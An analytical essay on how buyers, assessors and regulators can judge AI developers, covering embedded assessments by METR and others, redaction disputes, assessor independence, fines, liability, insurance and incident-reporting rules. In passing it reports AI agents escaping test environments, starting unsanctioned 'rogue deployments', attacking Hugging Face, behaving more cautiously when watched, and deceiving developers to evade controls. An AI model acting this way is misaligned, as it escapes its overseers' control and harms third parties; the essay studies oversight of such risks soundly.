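Aircraft regulators face a similar problem because they expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be so rare, at about one in a billion flight hours, that no series of test flights could prove it. Manufacturers instead analyse how parts could fail in combination, using measured failure rates. Nobody can yet analyse an AI model's behaviour this way, but certifiers could count the smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe, such as an agent escaping from a test environment or a monitor missing a forbidden action.

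Suppose careful developers average two such incidents a year and careless ones average six. If incidents occur independently, a certificate for developers with no more than three in a year would go to about 86% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.7 from one year of evidence.

This works only if the smaller failures predict the larger ones and the certifier can find them without relying on the developer's own count. Relying on that count would again favour developers that detect few of their failures. The methods used in Gujarat would help the certifier do this, because a certifier assigned at random, with a second team repeating part of its search, would have less reason to accept an incomplete log.

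## Outside assessors inside AI companies

A certifier mostly judges a company by its procedures and by samples of its paperwork. In 2026 some frontier developers began to give outside assessors much more access, including to unreleased models, training records and the staff who work on them. An assessor with that access can find faults that a developer's own reports leave out. Whether buyers and regulators hear about those faults depends on the assessor's agreement with the company.

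### What an assessor needs

An assessor's report helps outsiders tell firms apart only if the assessor can find faults, has no reason to overlook them, is allowed to publish them, and looks for the same faults at every firm.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 developers are trustworthy, as in the earlier examples, and that 20% of the trustworthy developers and 80% of the others have a serious weakness in how they control their internal models. A well-placed assessor finds 90% of these weaknesses and publishes everything it finds.

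| Conditions | Trustworthy firms with a clean report | Other firms with a clean report | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a firm with a clean report is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, independence and freedom to publish | 82% | 28% | 2.9 | 66% |
| The assessor sees so little that it finds only a quarter of the weaknesses | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 44% |
| The assessor wants repeat business and keeps quiet about half of what it finds | 91% | 64% | 1.4 | 49% |
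| The company can remove any finding it dislikes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 40% |

In the bottom row, the assessor may have done excellent work, but readers learn nothing from it because every report looks clean.

The table assumes that assessors look for the same weakness at every developer. If one assessor studies how a developer trains its models and another studies how a rival guards its weights, a buyer cannot tell from two clean reports which firm is more careful. Each firm also has a reason to suggest that assessors study what it does best.

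Good access includes talking to staff as well as reading documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says, because staff can point out which documents matter.

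### METR's pilot at four companies

In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR tried to run one procedure at several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report about all four.

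METR calls the companies' lack of a veto over the public report a meaningful improvement, because under some earlier agreements it had to submit its evaluations for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies had influence in other ways, though:

- A company could leave without any announcement until it had approved the use of its information.
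- A company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR depends on good relations with the companies, and says this affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

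METR volunteered all of this, which is a reason to believe the rest of its account.

The pilot is fairly good evidence about the four companies as a group. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It also said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had noted.

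METR's pilot is weaker evidence about the industry. Suppose six developers join such a pilot and the two with the worst private reports leave. Readers see a report on the other four and cannot tell that it describes the better part of the group. Nothing suggests this happened in METR's pilot, but the rules allowed it.

A reader can infer very little about any one company. If an anonymised finding concerns one of the four, a buyer can only put the chance that it concerns Google at 25%, and the three companies without the fault share the suspicion. A company's decision to stay in the pilot is only weak evidence in its favour. A careless company with an embarrassing private report could have left, but it had little reason to, because the public report would avoid inviting comparisons.

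METR tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Investigating one company at a time

Silent withdrawal is not a problem when an assessor investigates a known incident, because everyone knows which company is involved. In July, METR set out how outsiders could investigate such incidents, including what access they might need and how they should share their findings. In August, it published its own investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

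Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains the thinking behind that report in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can decide for themselves what it means and need to trust only that the assessor is not lying. The Hugging Face report came with an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave to AI models during the analysis. Cotra thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can.

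Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders judge the assessor. If assessors publish only a verdict, a thorough investigation and a lenient one can look the same. Buyers then have to decide which assessors to trust, which is no easier than deciding which developers to trust. Cotra adds that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

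Investigations of incidents still give an uneven picture of the industry, because they cover only the companies whose failures became public.

METR has also run two exercises that look almost like a common test. According to METR's list of updates, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found several new vulnerabilities.

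Comparing the number of vulnerabilities found at two companies can mislead a buyer if one company admitted more testers. Suppose both companies have ten vulnerabilities and each tester has a 40% chance of finding any one of them. A single tester finds four on average, while two testers working independently find an average of 6.4 between them, so the company that admitted two testers appears to have 60% more vulnerabilities. An assessor who wants to compare companies has to hold constant the number of testers, the time they have and the systems they may attack.

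The same list also shows that since October 2025 METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of any other developer's. Readers therefore know much more about the weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning than in Google's or Meta's, partly because Anthropic asked for the reviews.

### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On 22 September it published seven principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

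In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

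Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that new ones needed its approval for their reports until they understood its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that it has cut a lot.

These positions are compatible with what the two sources said, because a company can sincerely want an assessor to be independent and still want its lawyers to check every page. The episode still shows why outsiders should wait for the contract before giving a company credit for its promise, since both companies were praised in September, before they had given anything up.

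The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) reports that it had two security incidents earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. An assessor that holds secrets from four developers is also an attractive target for anyone who wants all of those secrets.

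Some of the proposed safeguards would make reports less useful, however. Reuters' sources mentioned having company employees watch the assessors at work, which might discourage other staff from speaking freely. They also mentioned barring assessors from working inside two companies at the same time. That would reduce the risk of assessors carrying secrets to a rival, but the people best able to compare two developers are those who have recently worked inside both.

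### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions.

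A month later OpenAI announced pilots with four assessors: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

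| Assessment | Scope | Access | What the company can remove or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Risks from internal AI agents over one month | Most capable internal models, and information on their use and monitoring | No veto; redactions and anonymity; a week's notice; silent exit |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | "Employee-like", for six people | No veto; redactions of sensitive information |
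| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls; six people for four months | Selected models and training data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them | Redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable; delay; limits on using what employees say |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal workings of models | Redactions; delay |
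| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a test of its monitoring to follow | Versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Redactions; delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions; delay; all results on internal-only models |

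The METR arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest. OpenAI's assessors cover narrower subjects, and Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms this for its own pilot, describing the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

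The clause on internal-only models matters because these are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will examine at least one of them but cannot publish results about it. The full findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, which can act on them, and a hospital choosing a supplier has to rely on the committee to do so.

Access to staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

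Limiting assessors to a list of approved staff can keep a fault hidden without anyone lying. Suppose five of 200 relevant employees know about a fault and the company approves 20 of the 200 at random. The list then has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If managers choose the 20, that chance could be zero. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

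Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark by a junior employee. It may also help readers, because a company takes a greater risk by formally confirming a false statement than by staying silent. But a refusal is ambiguous, since the statement might be wrong, secret or embarrassing.

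Several of these agreements let assessors describe the limits on their own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will likewise publish which access requests OpenAI granted or declined. Such statements help readers distinguish an assessor that found nothing from one that could not look, though they do not replace the missing evidence.

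Delays in publishing an assessor's findings can be harmless or serious, depending on their length. An assessor that finds a way to break into a company's systems should give the company time to fix the flaw before publishing. But a report that comes out three months late may describe a model that customers no longer use.

### When the public gets the verdict without the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how redaction works in practice. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The subject is sensitive because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

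METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more than readers of the four-company pilot received.

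Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want to read a document about how to speed up AI research. Yet METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers would gain the most from seeing such evidence, because competent experts could disagree about it. Evidence about more dangerous abilities tends to be more sensitive, so redactions are likely to be heaviest where outsiders most need to check the assessor's judgement.

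Even so, access to private documents revealed information that buyers could not have learned from Anthropic's publications. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

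METR also had a more important disagreement with Anthropic, over the company's own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might plausibly have crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

No assessor has published a similar comparison of the private and public risk reports of Google, Meta or OpenAI, so these disagreements don't show that Anthropic is less trustworthy than they are. Their public statements might match their private ones better than Anthropic's do, or much worse. The comparison at Anthropic shows how an assessor can catch a misleading summary. If METR could repeat it at each developer, it would help buyers choose between them.

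### How independent the assessors are

Critics doubt that assessors will report faults in companies they know so well. In September, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

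*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be disqualified by a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job.

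Amodei compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The objection is strong because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a critical report, but an AI company can decline to renew its agreement with an assessor. An assessor that expects this may soften its findings without being asked.

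Working in the company's offices may make assessors less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who attend staff drinks on Friday nights will find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Long placements would increase this risk, but they also give assessors time to learn how the company really works.

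Assessors can also depend on developers for money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it can afford this policy because it raised around $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and workspace. Even an assessor that takes no money from a developer relies on it for access to unreleased models, which the assessor cannot get anywhere else. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

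Anthropic's other main assessor, Faculty, has plenty of staff but a more obvious conflict of interest. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and it will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Coverage linked in Stan's article describes Anthropic as paying the firm that will evaluate it. If Anthropic also keeps its right to approve new evaluators' reports, a favourable report from Accenture would be much weaker evidence than one from METR.

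The defence of close-knit assessors is that few other people can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. Although Chiodo worries about impartiality, he told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. A rule that excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues at a frontier developer might leave assessors who were independent but easy to fool.

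Embedded assessors may also need help disguising who they are from the models they test. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious with employees of AI companies. An assessor using an employee's account could therefore see unusually good behaviour. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Several of the new agreements provide records from training and internal use, which would at least let assessors compare a model's behaviour in their tests with its behaviour elsewhere.

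METR's published work gives some evidence about how it handles the pressure. METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. An assessor that only wanted to please the company would have been less likely to do this. Anthropic's decision to give METR wider access five months after a critical review also counts in the company's favour, since a company that wanted a lenient assessor would have had little reason to do so.

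One assessor's good conduct may not protect the public for long, because a company can choose a different assessor next year. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund, which made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, would reduce the company's influence. Random assignment works less well when only a few organisations have the necessary skills, and all of them may already have worked with the same developers.

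### The conditions in the evaluators' letter

On 18 September, within a week of the first promises by Amodei and Altman, the AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for making embedded assessment work. The Forum is a coalition that includes METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage founded. Dozens of people signed its letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)).

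The signatories wanted outside assessors to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. They also wanted assessors to have access to the company's board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They asked each company to admit assessors with different perspectives and specialities. Some members of the coalition were negotiating for this kind of access themselves, so the letter was partly a bargaining position, though that does not make its conditions unreasonable.

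The agreements meet different parts of the list. Anthropic came closer on the depth of access it gave METR. OpenAI admitted four assessors with different specialities at once, and at least one of them, Transluce, can take its concerns directly to a board committee. Neither company gave up redactions. An agreement between two parties also cannot fully protect an assessor from retaliation, since the simplest way to retaliate is to let the agreement expire.

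### Levels of assurance

"We have an external assessor" can describe any of the arrangements in the table above, from a six-week study of selected tests to long-term access for a whole team. Labels for the depth of an assessment, like those accountants already use, would let buyers tell these arrangements apart. In a full audit, accountants collect enough evidence to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are accurate. In a review, which costs less, they mainly ask questions and look for oddities, and state only that they found no reason to think the accounts were wrong.

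Brundage's institute has proposed four levels of assurance for AI companies. They range from time-limited audits, in which the auditor has to take a good deal on trust, to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum has a simpler standard, AEF-1, for assessors' minimum working conditions. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

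Levels of assurance would also change which firms volunteer. Take the shallow assessor from the start of this section, which finds a quarter of serious weaknesses, and the deep one, which finds nine in ten. Suppose that a developer gains $10 million from a clean report and loses $20 million from a bad one:

| | Shallow assessment | Deep assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy firm's chance of a bad report | 5% | 18% |
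| Trustworthy firm's expected gain | $8.5 million | $4.6 million |
| Other firm's chance of a bad report | 20% | 72% |
| Other firm's expected gain | $4 million | −$11.6 million |

Trustworthy and untrustworthy firms both volunteer for the shallow assessment, but only trustworthy firms volunteer for the deep one. If buyers can see which level a developer chose, they can tell the two kinds of firm apart before the assessor reports any findings.

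This works only if the developer cannot block a bad report. If developers could withdraw secretly, an untrustworthy one would start the deep assessment too, because it would have a 28% chance of gaining $10 million and nothing to lose. The assessor would therefore have to announce every assessment at the start and disclose publicly if the developer ends it early.

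## What a regulator can do without knowing which firms to trust

A regulator with the right legal powers can demand access and punish a refusal, while an outside assessor has to negotiate for access and the company can let the agreement lapse. A regulator also has less need than a buyer to work out which developers are trustworthy, because even an untrustworthy developer has a reason to follow a rule if breaking it would leave it worse off.

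### One minimum standard for everyone

The simplest tool is a list of precautions that every developer must take. Suppose 40 of every 100 developers are careful and run a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, while the other 60 run a 1% risk. Requiring these precautions forces the other 60 to cut their risk to 0.4%.

| | Before the standard | After the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly risk | 0.64% | 0.28% |
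| Extra risk from choosing a careless developer | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Chance that a given developer is careful | 40% | 40% |

Buyers choose no better than before, since every developer now meets the standard, but a bad choice does less harm.

American state laws set minimum standards mainly for what developers publish. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so breaking a promise in it is riskier than breaking a voluntary pledge. But a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the promises vague, because precise ones increase the risk of a fine.

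The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out the details.

Many American campaigners want the government to write the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Federal standards would prevent companies from setting themselves easy targets. But officials may know less than developers about which precautions work, and a detailed standard could be out of date before it takes effect.

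### Inspection and fines

A standard achieves little if firms can safely ignore it. As with an industry body's penalties, what deters a firm that cares only about money is the average fine. If q is the chance that a regulator detects a violation, F the fine and G what the firm gains by cheating, deterrence requires

$$qF \ \ge\ G$$

If skipping a safety test gains a developer $100 million and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, the fine must be at least $2 billion to cancel out that gain on average.

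Fines under current law vary widely. The table below applies the formula to a single violation that gains the developer $100 million. It includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists the bill's maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Average fine at a 5% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter |
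|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $50,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $50,000 or $150,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, for a violation lasting a year | $365 million | $18 million | 27% |
| EU AI Act, for a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue | $900 million | $45 million | 11% |
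| EU AI Act, for a developer with $400 billion in yearly revenue | $12 billion | $600 million | 0.8% |

The maximum European fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore far higher for a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet, than for a start-up with an equally dangerous model.

A regulator might count one episode as several violations, and an offender may also lose customers or face lawsuits. But the state fines alone are much too small to outweigh a large commercial gain. They are better suited to lesser duties, such as filing a report on time.

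Very large fines have drawbacks too. A firm worth $500 million cannot pay $2 billion, so at a 5% chance of detection it risks only $25 million on average. And if inspectors wrongly accuse a careful firm in one year out of 100, a $2 billion fine costs that firm an average of $20 million a year. Improving detection avoids both problems, but it requires inspectors who understand the technology and can see what happens inside the company.

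If enforcement were strong enough, the opportunists in Tirole's model would behave well even in a group nobody trusted. Buyers still could not tell which firms were acting on principle, but this would matter less wherever inspectors could check what firms did.

### Government testing before release

The US government already examines some models before public release, under disputed terms. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework that officials reviewed with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in August. Companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the framework covers.

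The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to doubt that they can refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the resulting system as de facto licensing. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

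Testing of this kind could stop a dangerous model, whoever made it, but it does little to help a buyer choose. If the government clears every model that reaches the market and publishes no results, they all have the same credential. When the criteria are secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether a delay is due to a safety problem or a political quarrel.

A regulator's capacity matters as much as its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would run compulsory tests. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If developers submitted 20 models in a year and CAISI had enough staff to test six in time, 14 would reach the public without a completed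 test. Developers would also have a reason to submit their models when CAISI was busiest.

### Liability, bonds and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm after it happens, without anyone having to judge beforehand who is careful. In the earlier example, liability of $4 billion for a catastrophe costs a careful developer an average of $4 million a year and a careless one $40 million. If becoming careful costs $20 million a year, a careless developer would save an average of $16 million a year by doing so.

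| Conditions | Average payment if careless | Average payment if careful | Saved by becoming careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts trace every catastrophe and the firm pays in full | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |
| Courts trace one catastrophe in five | $8 million | $0.8 million | $7.2 million |
| The firm goes bankrupt after paying $900 million | $9 million | $0.9 million | $8.1 million |

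Liability justifies spending $20 million on care only in the first row. Harm from AI will often be difficult to trace to a particular model. A criminal who used AI to plan an attack may have used several models, and may never be caught. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were easier to trace because OpenAI admitted that they were its own.

A bond deals with bankruptcy by making the firm set money aside in advance. American coal-mining companies, for instance, generally have to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they dig. But a $4 billion deposit would cost every developer, careful or not, $160 million a year if the money could earn four percentage points more elsewhere.

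Compulsory insurance ties up much less money, but its effect depends on how well insurers can judge their customers. An insurer that knows 40% of developers are careful, but not which ones, would have to charge each developer about $25.6 million a year to cover its expected payments. Careful firms would then subsidize careless ones, and no firm could lower its premium by becoming more careful.

An insurer that inspects its customers can charge them different premiums:

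| Insurer's inspection | Premium after a pass | Premium after a fail | Average saved by becoming careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25.6 million | $25.6 million | Nothing |
| Passes 80% of careful firms and 20% of careless ones | $13.8 million | $34.9 million | $13 million |
| Passes 95% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones | $6.6 million | $38.8 million | $29 million |

Only the last inspection makes spending $20 million on care worthwhile. If insurers published their premiums, buyers would also gain a credential from a body that loses money when it is too lenient, unlike a certifier paid by the firms it certifies.

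Insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and the worst ones could exceed what any insurer can pay. The American nuclear industry faces a similar difficulty. Each reactor operator buys private cover, and after a large accident all operators must contribute to the cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives them a financial reason to care about one another's safety. In return, the law limits what they owe beyond that sum, so victims or taxpayers bear the risk of a costlier accident.

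The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such liability would be better suited to harm caused by rogue agents than to deliberate misuse by criminals.

### Letting firms choose how to be regulated

A regulator can also offer a choice of rules designed so that trustworthy and untrustworthy firms prefer different ones. Suppose a developer can pick either of these for its next model:

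- **A waiting period.** The regulator tests the model for three months, and the developer loses $60 million in sales.
- **Deep inspection.** The developer can release at once, but inspectors work inside the company, which costs it $20 million in staff time. They fine it $100 million if they find a serious violation. They find 60% of real violations and wrongly accuse 5% of firms that have committed none.

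An untrustworthy developer saves $50 million by cutting corners if it isn't caught, and the waiting period does not reveal that it cut them.

| Choice | Trustworthy developer | Untrustworthy developer |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | −$60 million | −$10 million, cutting corners |
| Deep inspection, keeping the rules | −$25 million | −$25 million |
| Deep inspection, cutting corners | Would not do this | −$30 million |

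The trustworthy developer chooses inspection and the untrustworthy one chooses to wait, so each reveals its type without the regulator having to guess.

The menu separates the two developers only if its terms are set correctly. If the wait costs less than $25 million, both prefer to wait. If it costs more than $75 million, both prefer inspection and keep the rules, which makes the public safer but leaves outsiders unable to tell the developers apart. If inspectors find fewer than 40% of violations, the untrustworthy developer chooses inspection and cuts corners anyway, so the menu benefits untrustworthy firms instead of exposing them.

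The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has run a similar scheme since 1982, excusing some workplaces from routine inspections if they first pass a thorough one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the scheme's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part.

The EU's code of practice offers AI developers a milder choice. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't must show this another way and may face more requests for information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The choice separates Meta from the rest of the hospital's shortlist, but it is weak evidence about which firms are trustworthy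 because signing involves no inspection as demanding as the one in the example.

### Compulsory reports and protected employees

A legal duty to report incidents makes it an offence to hide one, whereas a developer that hides an incident under OpenAI's voluntary framework breaks no law. Under the duty, a former employee or victim who reveals a hidden incident also reveals the offence.

SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July FRONTIER Act, the bill set a 72-hour limit, down from 15 days in an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would also have created a public register of large frontier developers and required the GAO to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the companies.

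Much depends on which incidents count. In the bill text that Rep. Trahan's office published, there were four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

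Only the second requires that someone was hurt, so regulators could learn from near-misses. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have counted as a loss of control. A vaguer definition would let companies decide what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology cites cybersecurity as a warning, because the United States passed a reporting law in 2022 and four years later still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

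Developers can report only what they detect or are told, which makes employees a useful source of information. Suppose 20 employees know about a violation that audits have a 5% chance of finding. If each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the overall chance of detection rises to 37%, and the fine needed to deter a $100 million gain falls from $2 billion to $273 million. If legal protection raises each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance of detection rises to 88% and a fine of $113 million is enough. In practice, employees' decisions to report are not fully independent, because one threat from management can silence them all.

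SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger. An engineer on another team who learns of a broken promise may have less protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions that the federal draft took from other bills.

### What happens when checking is expensive

Several recent papers use game theory to study how regulation affects trust in AI. They assume that people and companies gradually copy whichever strategy is most successful. The papers share many authors, so they don't independently confirm one another. They model how firms might behave and don't provide evidence about how actual firms behave.

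*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, users deal with a developer repeatedly, and each check costs them something. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, and others adjust to what they find. Developers are either safe, which costs extra, or unsafe, which risks a penalty.

For example, a developer might earn a payoff of 4 from each user in each of ten rounds. Safety costs 1 per round, and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5.

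| Type of user | Safe developer's average earnings per round | Unsafe developer's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts without checking | 3 | 3.5 |
| Always checks, and leaves after one bad round | 3 | 0.35 |

With these figures, being safe is more profitable for developers if at least 16% of users check. But once developers are safe, users gain nothing from checking and do better by stopping. When the share of checkers falls below 16%, being unsafe becomes more profitable again. Raising the penalty to 1.5 solves this, because an unsafe developer then earns only 2.5 from users who never check.

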